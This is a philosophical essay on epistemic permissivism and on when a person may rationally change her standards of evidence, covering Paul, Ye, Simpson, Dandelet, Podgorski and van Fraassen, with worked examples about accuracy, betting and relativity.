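Nadia loses nothing by refusing the pill, because she can weigh the testimony anyway. Refusing is harder to justify when a person can't get the evidence without undergoing the change. In *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), L. A. Paul argues that anyone who tries to be open-minded can face this situation.

An open-minded person who hears testimony that conflicts with her own experience should find out whether the speaker's experience supports it. Paul argues that she has to represent that experience accurately to do this, and that the natural way is to imagine being the speaker, with the speaker's feelings, beliefs and ways of making sense of things. Usually she learns something and remains much the same. But Paul calls some experiences *transformative*. They teach a person something she could not have learned otherwise, as seeing red for the first time does, and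 they also change what she cares about most. Sometimes they change how she reasons about evidence. If vividly imagining such an experience is enough to produce these effects, she can't examine the evidence fairly without risking a change in the abilities she uses to examine it.

Paul's main example is a sceptic talking to a religious believer. The believer says that people can sense God directly, somewhat as they sense colours, and that the sceptic will find the evidence only if he opens himself to it. Alvin Plantinga, whose account of religious belief Paul uses as a model, compares this kind of knowledge to knowing the taste of honey, which nobody can learn from a description. The sceptic refuses to try because he is afraid of becoming someone who would count as evidence what he now regards as self-deception. He is not afraid of finding evidence that would convince him as he is now. Paul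 concludes that the sceptic's refusal can be rational.

This may look like the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering his ship towards them. Everyone in that story knows that the song deranges people, and Ulysses expects to recover. On reflection, he prefers not to drown, both before and after the song. Paul compares him to someone who bans ice cream from the house because she knows she will eat it all.

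Paul then changes the story. The song now alters its hearers permanently, and people disagree about whether it harms them. Those who have heard it say it showed them a deep truth, while those who haven't think the hearers have lost the ability to see what happened to them. Nobody can settle the matter independently. Ulysses would normally decide by imagining how he would respond, but he can't imagine the song accurately without exposing himself to its effects. The hearers' testimony is of limited use too, because the song has changed the abilities and preferences they base it on. The ropes would no longer help either, since they restrain his actions and he fears a change in his mind.

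Paul gives the sceptic two reasons for refusing. He expects to reason worse afterwards, which is essentially Schoenfield's reason for refusing the pill, and he would be replacing himself with someone he can't recognise. Paul thinks that preserving oneself can matter more than gathering evidence. This second reason might justify refusing a change even if it would make him more accurate, so it doesn't support the old standards as a guide to truth. It also applies only to large changes. Dandelet remarks, in discussing a similar idea, that it isn't plausible that every small change in belief would make a person someone else. Ruth, for example, is still recognisably herself after coming to prefer unification.

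### When an immersion is worth the risk

Paul's sceptic treats the risk of corruption as a reason to refuse altogether. One can also ask how large the risk must be to outweigh the chance of learning something.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she acts. Neth illustrates the theorem in *Rational Aversion to Information* with a race between two horses that a gambler thinks equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so for now she should not bet. A weather report would tell her which horse has a 75% chance. A bet on that horse would have an expected value of 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25, so she should listen to the report.

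Neth points out that the proof assumes she is certain she will update by conditionalization. Suppose she thinks there is a chance *c* that the report will lead her to back the wrong horse, a bet with an expected value of −$1.25. Listening is then worth 0.25 − 1.5*c* dollars, and she should refuse to listen if *c* is more than one in six. Neth quotes Frank Ramsey's remark that learning something might, for psychological reasons, "profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". Neth's paper is about people who may fail to follow their own conditional probabilities. Judged by her old standards, someone who expects to acquire new ones is in the same position.

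The same reasoning can be applied to accuracy. Ada has a credence of 0.1 in some claim, so her expected Brier error is 0.09. She could spend a year living among people who accept the claim. She thinks that, whether the claim is true or false, there is a probability *r* that she would learn the truth during the year, which would reduce her error to zero. Otherwise she would learn nothing relevant but would absorb her companions' standards and come home with a credence of 0.6. By her present standards, that credence has an expected error of 0.34.

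Her expected error if she goes is therefore (1 − *r*) × 0.34. This is less than 0.09, her expected error if she stays at home, only if *r* is greater than 1 − 0.09/0.34, or about 0.74. If she thinks the year has an even chance of revealing the truth, her expected error from going is 0.17, almost twice as high as from staying, so by her old standards she should stay at home.

If Ada could bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did, to return to 0.1 whenever the year revealed nothing, her expected error from going would be (1 − *r*) × 0.09, which is an improvement for any *r* above zero. She wants the evidence the year might reveal, and refuses to go only because she would also come back with the new standards.

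The required probability depends on how far the new standards would move her and on how confident she is already. If her present credence is *p* and she would otherwise end up at *q*, *r* must exceed

(*p* − *q*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²].

If Ada would come home with a credence of only 0.3, a probability of about 0.31 is enough. If she now has a credence of 0.01 and would come home with 0.6, she needs a probability of about 0.97. So the more certain a person is, the less willing she should be to risk her standards, whether or not her certainty has any good basis.

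The result also depends on how the change is divided up. Suppose that Ada makes a series of short visits instead of going for a year, that each visit raises her credence by 0.1 if it reveals nothing, and that she decides on each one separately. The first visit is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of revealing the truth. Once her credence reaches 0.5, she needs a chance of only about 4%. She would approve each of five visits that barely met these requirements, although their combined chance of revealing the truth would be about 25% and she would have required 74% for a single visit with the same result. To avoid this, she would have to judge the whole series by the standards she had at the beginning, but the rule that the old standards decide doesn't by itself specify how old they must be.

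In real cases, the hardest part is estimating *r*. Ada could ask people who have already spent such a year, but those who came home with new standards may sincerely report that the year revealed the truth when it only changed how they weigh the evidence. She may be right to discount their reports for this reason, but she would then lose most of the evidence that could have raised her estimate.

### Changes that people now admire

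Suppose a landowner's upbringing has taught him to give no weight to what his servants say about their own lives. If he tried to see things as they do, he might come to believe them, and by his present standards that would be a kind of corruption. On this argument, it seems he should not try. Most people would now think better of him if he tried, and historians of science describe revolutions that might have failed the same test. In her own paper, Paul makes a moral case for empathy: people with power over others need to understand how those others experience the world. She has not found a way to reconcile this with her conclusion. In a 2020 draft, she says she finds her argument for closed-mindedness repugnant but has no plausible counter-argument.

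One reply is that many admirable changes weren't changes in ultimate standards. The landowner probably ignores his servants because he believes they are dishonest or foolish. If so, he could discover by his own standards that he is wrong, for instance by checking what they say about the harvest.

A defender of the old standards can also point out that people pick their examples with hindsight. We admire the changes that led to standards we now share. Someone who joins a cult may look back on her conversion with as much satisfaction as the reformed landowner, and a policy of welcoming such changes would have allowed both conversions. The landowner can't adopt a policy of accepting only the good changes, because he would have to use the standards he already has to tell which ones are good.

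Besides, the argument counts only against the decision to change, not against the beliefs that follow. Schoenfield advises against taking the pill, but says not to worry if you already have. She is less sure that you shouldn't worry when the change comes late in life. Standards that people absorbed as children have usually shaped everything else they think. A view they picked up in graduate school may conflict with older standards they still hold, and finding out where it came from gives them a reason to check whether it does.

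These replies don't help a landowner who has no deeper reason for ignoring his servants and is nearly certain that they have nothing to teach him. The argument implies that he is rational to keep his distance. A defender can say that this means only that his decision fits his standards, and that he is still badly wrong about his servants. This seems right, but it means that a person can follow the rule perfectly and keep terrible standards for life.

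### The same argument from the other side

Paul acknowledges that the believer can reason as the sceptic does. If she tries sympathetically to see the world his way, she may lose her faith and, as she sees it, damage her ability to perceive God. So both may be rational to refuse, and then neither will ever learn what the other claims to know. In Ada's case, someone who already has her companions' standards would expect his credence of 0.6 to be more accurate than hers, so he would advise her to go even if she had no chance of learning anything during the year.

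A defender can accept all this. The argument is about what a person should do given her standards, and we should expect people with different standards to sometimes receive different advice. Two doctors who disagree about a drug can each be right to prescribe what they think will work, although at most one of them is right about the drug.

Schoenfield thinks that someone who relies on her argument can keep a belief they know their upbringing produced, but only if they recognise that the people who disagree with them are just as rational. Paul's sceptic doesn't concede this, since he thinks that believing would make him irrational. If he is right, he has a further reason to refuse, but he can't show that he is right by pointing out that he would refuse, because the believer would refuse too.

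The symmetry is a more serious problem if the argument is meant to show which changes of standards are improvements. The argument counts against moving from the sceptic's standards to the believer's and also against moving back, so it supports whichever standards a person already has. If someone had slipped Nadia one of the standards-changing pills this morning, the same reasoning would imply that she should now refuse the antidote.

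## Is loyalty to one's present standards arbitrary?

Suppose Nadia has now weighed the testimony and believes the defendant is guilty, but still thinks another juror could rationally believe he is innocent. If someone asks why she believes he is guilty rather than innocent, she can answer that, by her standards, the testimony supports guilt. But she thinks the other juror's standards are rational too, so why does she follow her own? Roger White raised this difficulty in 2005, as did Richard Feldman, another defender of uniqueness, in 2007. They argue that a permissivist who appeals to standards has only moved the arbitrariness from her beliefs to her standards.

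### The regress

Ye (2019), in *The Arbitrariness Objection Against Permissivism*, sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that if a person learns that a rival set of standards is as rational as her own, she can keep hers only arbitrarily. The second is that it is irrational to hold standards that one can keep only arbitrarily. So nobody can rationally keep her standards after learning that a rival set is equally rational. Permissivism might still be true, but people could rely on it only as long as they didn't know that it applied to them.

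Ye calls a choice arbitrary if the person bases it on an epistemically irrelevant feature. Choosing by coin toss is an obvious example, but a choice can be arbitrary without being random. If Nadia kept her standards because she was used to them, or because they helped her sleep, that would be arbitrary too.

Podgorski's *Dynamic Permissivism* gives an example that makes the worry hard to dismiss. Suppose Nadia learns that, when she was a child, a scientist tossed a coin to decide which of two sets of standards to give her, knowing that the two would lead to opposite opinions on some question. Podgorski thinks Nadia should become less confident of her opinion on that question. Choosing her standards this way is much like tossing a coin to choose the opinion and implanting it directly. The opinion looks good by Nadia's standards, but that is little reassurance when the coin selected those standards.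 Podgorski adds that the way people ordinarily acquire their standards is no more sensitive to the truth.

Schoenfield answers, as she does about the pills, that Nadia thinks her own standards are more likely to lead her to the truth. Nadia has to rely on those standards to think so, but a defender of uniqueness, who believes that only one set of standards is rational, also can't show that her own set is the rational one without relying on it. If people had to justify their standards independently, nobody could keep any, and the result would be general scepticism.

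This answer shows that Nadia isn't at fault merely because she lacks an independent justification. But unlike the defender of uniqueness, she has conceded that her rival is equally rational, and Ye thinks this concession matters. On a common reply to scepticism, people may trust their own standards by default until they learn that competing standards are equally good in some important respect. Someone who expects the future to resemble the past doesn't have to refute a person who expects the opposite, because she has no reason to think his way of reasoning is rational. Nadia does have such a reason, so she can't rely on the default.

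Whether Nadia loses the default depends on the way in which the two sets of standards are equal. If she learned that the other juror's standards were just as reliable as hers, she would clearly need a further reason to prefer her own. Learning that they were equally rational would have the same effect only if equally rational standards must also seem to her equally likely to lead to the truth, and Schoenfield denies that they must.

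### Simpson's detectives

Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that Schoenfield's denial is hard to maintain. Nadia has to judge the other juror's standards by her own, and by her own they are less accurate, both in this trial and in general, so she can identify a defect in them. We normally blame people for reasoning with such defects, and nobody deserves blame for doing something permissible. It seems to follow that the other juror's standards aren't permissible and that Nadia should stop calling them rational.

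Schoenfield would reject the step from inaccuracy to blame. She thinks two people can attend to the right considerations, weigh them differently, and both be fully rational. Simpson grants that this view is consistent, but some standards are surely inaccurate enough to be irrational, and he doubts that she can give a principled account of where the limit lies. Also, Nadia can see the defect in the other juror's standards, but the other juror can't see it when judging by those standards, so it isn't obvious that the other juror deserves blame for it.

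Simpson also imagines someone who is 60% confident of a claim but thinks 20% confidence would be equally rational. She can place a bet that returns $2 for every $1 staked if the claim is true. At 60% confidence, she expects to gain 20 cents per dollar. At 20%, she would expect to lose 60 cents. Simpson finds it hard to see how the bettor can choose between taking and refusing the bet when she regards both degrees of confidence as rational. But if the bettor thinks the claim is 60% likely, she should take the bet. The fact that someone else could rationally refuse it doesn't reduce her expected winnings. She has a problem only if she thinks 20% is just as likely to be accurate.

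Simpson wants a reason for loyalty that doesn't require a person to find fault with her rivals, and he looks for it in people's abilities. In his example, two detectives, Veronica Mars and Nancy Drew, are working together for the first time and have the same evidence about two suspects. Mars is 70% confident that the first is guilty, and Drew is 70% confident that the second is. Mars is very good at noticing when a witness is insincere, so she assesses each piece of testimony separately. Drew is bad at this but good at seeing what story a large, varied body of evidence supports, so she assesses the testimony as a whole. Each has a long record of solving similar cases in her own way.

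Each method works better for the detective who uses it, though neither is better in itself. Mars therefore has an epistemic reason to use her method, and can still think Drew is right to use another. She would still have that reason if she learned that she first picked up the method by chance, because her record since then is evidence that it works.

The example becomes less permissive if each detective knows how good the other's record is. A client who knew that both were right equally often would probably consider the two suspects about equally likely to be guilty, and it is hard to see why Mars and Drew shouldn't do the same. Simpson accepts that their opinions may then have to move closer together, and perhaps match. But he thinks Mars can keep her opinion if she knows her own methods and record well and knows only that Drew's record might be as good.

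Ye objects that the explanation doesn't cover everyone. Every rational method would suit someone who is perfect at all cognitive tasks equally well, so she would have to choose arbitrarily, while ordinary people would not. It would be strange if people could avoid arbitrariness only because of their limitations.

The explanation also has difficulty with deeper standards. Mars's way of treating testimony is a derived standard, which she uses because it has worked for her. Drew trusts her own method for the same reason, so they share the deeper standard of relying on what has worked. If they disagreed about whether past success is a guide to future success, facts about their abilities wouldn't settle the disagreement. Such facts don't help Ruth either, because her abilities didn't change when she went from preferring simplicity to preferring unification.

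For derived standards, though, Simpson's account gives sensible results about when to switch. If Mars started to lose her hearing and could no longer catch a liar's hesitation, she would have a good epistemic reason to adopt a method more like Drew's. If she adopted it on a whim, she would be trading a method that worked for her for one she had no reason to think she could use.

### Ye's case for accepting the arbitrariness

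Ye thinks that no appeal to standards will remove the arbitrariness. Against Schoenfield, she argues that Nadia's reasoning is circular. Nadia keeps her standards because she believes they are more likely to lead to the truth. This belief is a good reason only if it is rational, and it is rational only if her standards are still rational for her to hold. But she was trying to establish whether they still are, now that she knows about a rival set. Some philosophers tolerate a milder circularity, in which a person follows a rule while arguing that the rule is reliable. Ye thinks Nadia's reasoning is worse, because she uses her conclusion as a premise.

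Nadia might look instead for a reason that even the other juror could accept. Suppose she finds an epistemically valuable feature that only her standards have, and the other juror can recognise its value without adopting Nadia's standards. Then the other juror can tell, by her own standards, that Nadia's are better in that respect. Ye says this would cast doubt on whether the other juror's standards were rational, and so on whether the case was permissive.

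Ye therefore rejects the premise that it is always irrational to hold a belief one can only choose arbitrarily. We don't apply such a rule to actions. Someone who likes steak and pizza equally may toss a coin to decide which to order. Ye suggests that theories can be like this, since one may be slightly simpler and another slightly more faithful to the data, with no uniquely rational way to balance the two virtues. If a person knows that the two theories explain her data equally well, Ye sees nothing wrong with her picking one. Ye presumes that if this is acceptable for beliefs, it is acceptable for standards too.

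An obvious difference is that steak and pizza can both satisfy a diner, but a claim and its denial can't both be true. If Nadia chooses her verdict by tossing a coin, she has only a 50% chance of being right. Ye replies that this is a reason not to toss the coin only if she has a better alternative. Normally she could examine the evidence instead, but once she has found that it permits both beliefs, her only other option is to suspend judgement. If a true belief scores 1, suspending judgement 0 and a false belief −1, the coin has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as suspending judgement.

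That result depends on treating truth and error symmetrically. For someone who scores a false belief at −4, the coin has an expected score of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so she should suspend judgement. Someone who scores them symmetrically would have to think it worth believing any claim even slightly more likely than not. Ye says only that the symmetric measure is plausible, so her defence doesn't cover people who have good reason to be more cautious, as jurors do.

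It is also doubtful whether Nadia would form a belief. Podgorski says it is close to psychologically impossible to form a belief while finding the case for the opposite view just as compelling. If Nadia remembered the coin, she would presumably still think the defendant was as likely to be innocent as guilty. She could announce a verdict, but it would be a guess.

The objection Ye takes most seriously concerns plans. Suppose someone tosses a coin today and comes to believe that it will rain on Saturday. Since she has no reason to treat the result as binding, it seems she could plan to switch to the opposite belief tomorrow without new evidence. But she would then be planning to believe something she now thinks is false, which makes no sense if she wants to know whether it will rain.

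Ye answers by comparing the plan to a decision about having a child. A woman who now values her career above a family may expect to reverse those priorities once she is a parent. Pettigrew asks why she should decide only by the values she has now, and Ye asks the same question about beliefs. If a person knows that her present and future points of view are both rational, she can't justify favouring the present one by saying that the future belief will be false, because that assumes her present belief is true.

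One can't say which belief is more likely to be true without relying on one of them. That seems right if someone chose her belief by tossing a coin. It is less convincing if she reached it by weighing the evidence, because to take the neutral view she would have to disregard her own assessment of that evidence. Ye's answer also gives up the main premise of the case for the old standards, that people have to decide by the standards they have at the time. As a result, her view rules out very little. Under it, someone could adopt new standards every morning without being irrational, as long as she knew that each set was rational. That person certainly seems confused, and if she is, Ye has conceded too much.

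### Dandelet's dilemma

Everyone in this dispute has assumed that Nadia can regard her own standards as better for her to use while regarding other standards as rational. Dandelet asks what kind of attitude this could be. In her example, adapted from *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth believes that Mr Darcy has deliberately wronged Mr Wickham. Jane has the same evidence but worries more about error, so she suspends judgement. According to standards permissivism, both may be rational. Jane wouldn't take a pill that gave her Elizabeth's standards, because she thinks her own strike a better balance between gaining truth and avoiding error.

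Dandelet points out that people can value things in two ways. Jane values her balance *categorically* if she thinks everyone ought to share it, and *conditionally* if she thinks that she and people relevantly like her ought to have it but that others have no reason to.

If Jane values it categorically, she thinks that Elizabeth, and anyone else who responds to the evidence differently from her, is making an epistemic mistake. This sounds very much like uniqueness. A defender of uniqueness could let Jane call Elizabeth's belief "permitted" and point out that they still agree on the important claim that there is one best response to the evidence. The permissivist would then be explaining people's dislike of arbitrary switching by saying that nearly everyone holds something close to uniqueness, which the permissivist thinks is false. She could have given that explanation without mentioning standards.

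One reply is to treat permissivism as a theory about the word "rational", on which calling a belief rational is true or false only relative to some set of standards. Jane can then truly say, relative to her own standards, that only one response is rational. This doesn't conflict with the theory, which is about what such statements mean. Dandelet thinks this position may have merit but is not the one permissivists set out to defend. Schoenfield, Kelly and Pettigrew all make claims about which beliefs are rational for whom, and don't present them as claims about what "rational" means.

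The permissivist could instead distinguish the best response from a rational one. Jane would then say that Elizabeth is fully rational but hasn't struck the best balance. Dandelet allows that this might work, but thinks the permissivist would have to explain what this kind of rationality is, why it matters, and why it is what permissivists and their opponents disagree about.

This reply is stronger when standards are priors. People often think that a colleague has weighed the evidence badly without thinking her irrational, and Ruth can think the same of her earlier self. She must then hold that one degree of confidence is best by her own standards, but not that it is the only rational one. She would still have to explain why being rational has any value for a person whose priors lead her to inaccurate beliefs.

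The conditional option avoids implying that Elizabeth is making a mistake. But if Jane thinks that only certain people have reason to share her caution, something about those people must explain why. Dandelet compares this to thinking that only people with brown hair have reason to care about their friends, which is unreasonable because hair colour has no intelligible connection with friendship. Other conditional attitudes are easy to explain. A person can think it best to spend an afternoon with someone most people have no reason to visit, because the two are friends.

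Jane might say that caution is part of who she is, which is close to Callahan's view that people shape themselves through their epistemic commitments. But this defense, like Paul's appeal to self-preservation, covers only large changes, and the permissivist needs a reason that covers small ones too. If the permissivist insists that every change threatens Jane's identity, Dandelet replies that a permissivist who never mentions standards could equally say that being agnostic on exactly this evidence is part of Jane's personality. The permissivist could also say that Jane's attitude doesn't need to be reasonable, but that wouldn't show that Jane is right to refuse the pill.

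Simpson's detective example gives the sort of explanation Dandelet asks for. Mars should treat testimony her way, and other people shouldn't, because she can hear when people are lying and they can't. So the conditional option seems workable for derived standards that depend on a person's abilities. It is much harder to say what fact about Jane could make her degree of caution right for her and wrong for Elizabeth.

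Li (2018), in *The Demands of Epistemic Rationality*, finds a similar difficulty when he asks what it is to have a standard. A good account should ascribe to people the standards they intuitively have and explain why a person must follow her own rational standards when others are equally rational. Li considers accounts that treat having a standard as a matter of belief and others that treat it as a matter of disposition, and argues that none does both. If he is right, permissivists haven't yet explained what Jane is loyal to in a way that shows why she should be loyal to it.

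### Concern for truth without standards

Dandelet's own explanation of why people refuse to switch doesn't mention standards. She compares concern for truth to a husband's love for his wife. An agnostic who ignores Pascal's advice may have no stronger desire for true beliefs than someone who follows it, but she decides what to believe on the basis of evidence alone.

One attraction of this account is that any permissivist can accept it, including one who thinks that a single person may have several rational options. Dandelet also hopes it will explain what is wrong with wishful thinking. Even if a wishful thinker ends up with a belief that fits her evidence, we can criticise her for letting her wishes influence it.

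Dandelet concedes that her account doesn't cover switches that bring no benefit. She compares them to changing toothpaste. Someone who has chosen Colgate and has no reason to prefer Crest will stick with Colgate. She thinks the cases that need explaining are those in which people refuse to switch even though switching would bring some benefit.

The toothpaste example explains why people rarely switch for no reason, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to do so. A shopper who switches to Crest for no reason isn't being irrational. If beliefs are like toothpaste, a person who changes her standards every morning is unusual but not at fault. So on Dandelet's account, people are at fault if they switch standards for money, comfort or approval, but not if they switch for no reason.

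Dandelet's account is also little help with people who change their minds about what counts as evidence. Paul's sceptic and believer may both be determined to attend only to evidence, but they disagree about whether a feeling of God's presence is evidence. If the sceptic came to treat the feeling as evidence, he would be responding only to what he took to be evidence both before and after the change. His concern for truth, as Dandelet describes it, gives him no reason to make the change or to resist it.

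### Podgorski's norms for thinking

Podgorski suggests that the mistake is to ask which beliefs fit a person's total evidence at a given moment. He thinks the rules of rationality govern processes, such as considering whether something is true. He proposes that it is rational to form or reaffirm a belief by considering a question only if the evidence one takes into account supports that belief. On this view, nobody has to reconsider a question every time a new fact bears on it, or recall everything relevant when she does. For example, someone who hears a radio programme that casts doubt on her paper's thesis should normally reconsider it, but not if her apartment is on fire.

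People can therefore have the same evidence and rationally disagree. Suppose two historians believe a letter is genuine. One receives a box of 240 documents which together show it is a forgery, so she has to reconsider. The other comes across the same documents one at a time, a month apart, over 20 years. Each is such weak evidence that reopening the question would be a waste of time, so she never does. The historians end up with the same evidence and opposite beliefs, and Podgorski thinks neither has been irrational.

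This gives the first historian a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness. She can accept that her colleague is rational and still trust her own belief more, because her colleague has never put the documents together. The second historian is in a weaker position, because if she learns that someone with the same documents has thought about them more carefully and disagrees, she has a reason to reconsider. Podgorski's view therefore supports loyalty only for people who have been more diligent than their rivals. He acknowledges that it leaves comparatively little room for rational disagreement among academics in a dispute, since considering the question carefully is part of their job. The same presumably applies to one of the permissivists' favourite examples, palaeontologists who disagree about the dinosaurs.

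The view permits some changes of mind without new evidence. If the second historian spent a weekend going through her files, she would rightly conclude that the letter was a forgery. If a pill gave her that belief without her considering the question, Podgorski's rule wouldn't directly apply to the change. But the next time she considered the question, she could reaffirm the belief only if the evidence she took into account supported it.

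Podgorski's proposal allows for many rational sets of standards, but if there are many, the regress returns when someone's standards change. He avoids this by adding that any body of evidence supports the same conclusions for everyone. In that case, Ruth can't defend both of her views by saying that she weighed the evidence differently. If she took all the measurements into account both times, she drew the wrong conclusion from them at least once.

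## The case for judging by the new standards

Ruth now thinks she was right to start caring about unification. She couldn't have defended the switch by her earlier standards, and if those standards decide the matter, her present approval is irrelevant. People give hindsight more weight when they discuss the history of science. A physicist today will say that her predecessors were right to give up Newton's absolute time, judging by standards she learned from them.

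### Approval after the event

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Empirical Stance* (2002), van Fraassen says that scientific revolutions are asymmetric. People who have come through one can make sense of the old view and ratify the change, while those who haven't yet done so find the new view absurd. They can make the transition, but they can't justify it. In *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions*, Kindi (2011) quotes a stronger statement from the book, that the new theory may seem inconsistent or even meaningless to people before the revolution.

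This is a more extreme predicament than Ruth's, because she understood the unifying theory all along and had a credence of 10% in it. Someone who thinks a theory is nonsense has no credence in it at all, so she can't calculate how much accuracy she would expect to lose by adopting it. Van Fraassen makes a similar point about decisions. A person usually weighs a decision using the probabilities and values she had beforehand, but in a revolution those are in dispute.

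He then argues that a theory of rationality can't simply condemn the people who adopt the new standards. We endorse and even celebrate the great scientific revolutions, so it would be paradoxical if our epistemology also judged the people who made them to be seriously irrational. He therefore treats revolutions as a test that any empiricist account of knowledge has to pass.

The paradox is less severe than it looks. A family can be glad that the father bet the rent on a horse that won and still think he was foolish to do it. Similarly, we can be glad that some physicists adopted relativity early without thinking they had good reasons. Our belief in relativity doesn't depend on theirs, because we have a century of experiments they knew nothing about. In a passage Kindi quotes, van Fraassen himself asks whether people overcame such crises by reason or by "lucky epistemic mutation".

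To rule out luck, he must also claim that we endorse the revolutionaries' reasoning as well as their conclusions. We often do. Physics teachers still present Einstein's reasoning about clocks and light signals as a model of good thinking. But if that reasoning was good and Einstein's contemporaries could follow it, they may have been able to justify the change before making it. It is hard to name a revolution that fits the argument, in which people reasoned well but had no reasons they could have recognised in advance.

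The philosopher Ernan McMullin doubts that Galileo's revolution in mechanics was like that. Kindi reports that McMullin finds no moment at which the apparent absurdity of the next step blocked progress. On his account, Galileo moved by increments and never clearly saw himself as choosing between two alternatives. Van Fraassen admitted in reply that he had never asked whether the contemporaries of Galileo or Copernicus felt the despair he had described, but he maintained that the difficulty lies in the logical relation between the old theory and the new one, whatever the participants felt. Kindi suspects that van Fraassen sees a gap between the theories because he treats them as self-contained units, which working scientists don't do.

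If McMullin is right, nobody had to change standards all at once, and each small change may have been reasonable by the standards of the moment. But that doesn't show that the original standards would have approved of the overall change. Ada's short visits led her, through steps she found acceptable, to a credence she would have refused to risk in a single step.

### What a successor has to explain

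Van Fraassen doesn't think later approval is enough by itself. He compares replacing a theory to a royal succession, in which a claimant needs credentials. A new theory must have successes of its own and stand in the right relation to its predecessor. Above all, people who accept it must be able to explain how the old theory could have been as successful as it was despite being false.

Van Fraassen rejects scientific realism, but realists accept a similar requirement. Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* lists it among the theses of realism.

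Relativity shows what a good explanation of this kind looks like. In Newton's mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*. In Einstein's special theory of relativity, it is γ*mv*, where

γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km/s. A moving clock also runs slow by the factor γ. When *v* is much smaller than *c*, γ is approximately 1 + *v*²/2*c*².

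The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 km/s, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed *v*²/*c*² is one part in a hundred million, and γ exceeds 1 by half of that, about 5 parts in a billion. A clock moving at 30 km/s for a year would lose about a sixth of a second.

Someone who accepts relativity can see why Newton's mechanics worked so well for planets and cannonballs, because its errors at those speeds were too small for anyone in his time to measure. She can also predict that it will fail at high speeds. At 60% of the speed of light, the Lorentz factor γ is 1.25, so Newton's formula gives only 80% of the true momentum.

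Relativity can explain why Newton's mechanics succeeded, but not the other way round. Muons are particles that form high in the atmosphere. At rest, they last about 2.2 millionths of a second on average. Even at nearly the speed of light they would cover only about 660 metres in that time, yet many reach the ground from a height of ten kilometres or more. According to relativity, this is because they decay more slowly when they are moving so fast. Someone who kept Newton's mechanics unchanged couldn't explain why relativity gets this right. So only a physicist who has gone through the revolution can account for the successes of both theories.

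### How far the standards changed

Physicists changed their theory of space, time and motion, but it doesn't follow that they changed their standards of evidence. They compared predictions with measurements both before and after 1905, and the muon measurements would have counted against Newtonian theory even by a Newtonian's own standards.

Physicists may have changed their minds about what makes a concept intelligible. Before Einstein, most physicists assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't. Einstein asked how anyone could tell, described a procedure that uses light signals, and showed that observers in relative motion would get different answers. In the 1920s the physicist Percy Bridgman drew a general lesson from this, arguing that a physical concept has no meaning apart from the operations people use to apply it. That was a new standard, but physicists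 could accept relativity without adopting it.

Van Fraassen thinks both sides of a scientific revolution can follow the same rule if it is vague enough. His example is Newton's Fourth Rule of Philosophizing. Under this rule, scientists should treat what they have inferred from the phenomena by induction as true or very nearly true, despite any rival hypotheses, until new phenomena make it more exact or reveal exceptions. A conservative can use the first part to protect Newton's mechanics from speculation, while a revolutionary can use the last part to overthrow it.

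If physicists followed the Fourth Rule throughout, one of their deepest standards survived the revolution, and they could use it to defend the change once the exceptions had turned up. In *Epistemic Options*, Lipton finds it hard to say in general whether scientists who disagree during a revolution have different policies for forming beliefs or make different judgements under the same policy. They may disagree about whether the old theory's problems can be solved. They may also agree on which qualities make a theory good but weigh them differently, and it isn't obvious whether that amounts to having different policies.

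Ruth's change was of this last kind. Her standards changed in the probability model, because her priors changed. But they may not have changed in the rule model, if her rule was only to prefer simple and unifying theories and she had never settled how much each quality should count.

To meet van Fraassen's requirement, Ruth would have to explain why preferring simplicity had served physicists as well as it did. Suppose she looks up 20 old disputes. In 15 of them the simpler theory was also the more unifying one, and it won 13 times. In the other five the simpler theory and the more unifying theory were rivals, and the more unifying one won four times. Someone who always backed the simpler theory would have been right 14 times, and someone who always backed the more unifying theory 17 times. Ruth can say that simplicity did well because it usually came with unification. A defender of simplicity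 can likewise credit simplicity for 13 of unification's 17 successes, but not for the other four.

Five disputes are too few to prove much. But if the record were longer and equally lopsided, even a physicist who still held Ruth's old standards would have a reason to change her mind, provided she cared about track records. The better the explanation the new standards provide, the more likely the old standards would also have recommended the switch. Relativity is therefore an awkward precedent for someone who wants the new standards to decide, since it is convincing partly because physicists could see what was wrong with the old theory without them.

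### Approval that comes too late

Later approval also doesn't help a person who has to decide now. Kindi's main complaint is that van Fraassen explains how scientists come to adopt new standards without showing that it was rational for them to do so at the time. He explains the change by appealing to something like emotion, which alters how their situation looks to them. She objects that an emotion can cause a change without being a reason for it.

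A defender might reply that van Fraassen never promised compelling reasons. On his view, a step is rational if reason permits it, and reason mainly demands that a person's beliefs be coherent. Kindi answers that this permits too much. If keeping the old theory or adopting some third one would have been just as rational, calling the scientists' step rational does little to vindicate it.

She also finds it unclear when anyone could check for coherence. If scientists check after the revolution, the result comes too late to inform their decision. If they check beforehand, they find the new theory unintelligible, so they can't tell whether it is consistent with their beliefs.

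Michael Friedman, the other philosopher Kindi discusses, agrees that a change of framework is easier to justify in hindsight. From the standpoint of the later framework, the earlier one is a special case that holds approximately under certain conditions, but he stresses that the later framework is superior only from that standpoint. He asks how it could become a live option for people who still hold the earlier one, and answers that philosophers help to prepare for the change by working out new concepts, such as a relativised conception of time, before scientists need them. If so, the future revolutionaries already have some grasp of the new view, and it isn't as absurd to them as van Fraassen supposes.

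As Lipton explains, van Fraassen points out that even before the change, the observations that support a theory also show how far it goes beyond them. By 1900, two centuries of astronomy supported Newton's laws of motion at speeds of tens of kilometres per second. Those observations were almost equally probable under special relativity, so the likelihood ratio between the two theories was close to 1. A careful Newtonian could have realised that applying the same laws at half the speed of light was extrapolation.

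Lipton finds this interesting but doubts that it solves the original problem. A person may know that her theory is optional at high speeds and still be unable to make sense of its rival. To explain why scientists would want to develop a new theory at all, he thinks one should begin with Thomas Kuhn's observation that the old theory keeps failing to deal with certain anomalies, until some scientists try something completely different. This seems a more promising account of how people could be rational before the change, but it gives the new standards no role, because the anomalies are failures by the old standards.

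### Rationality at a single time

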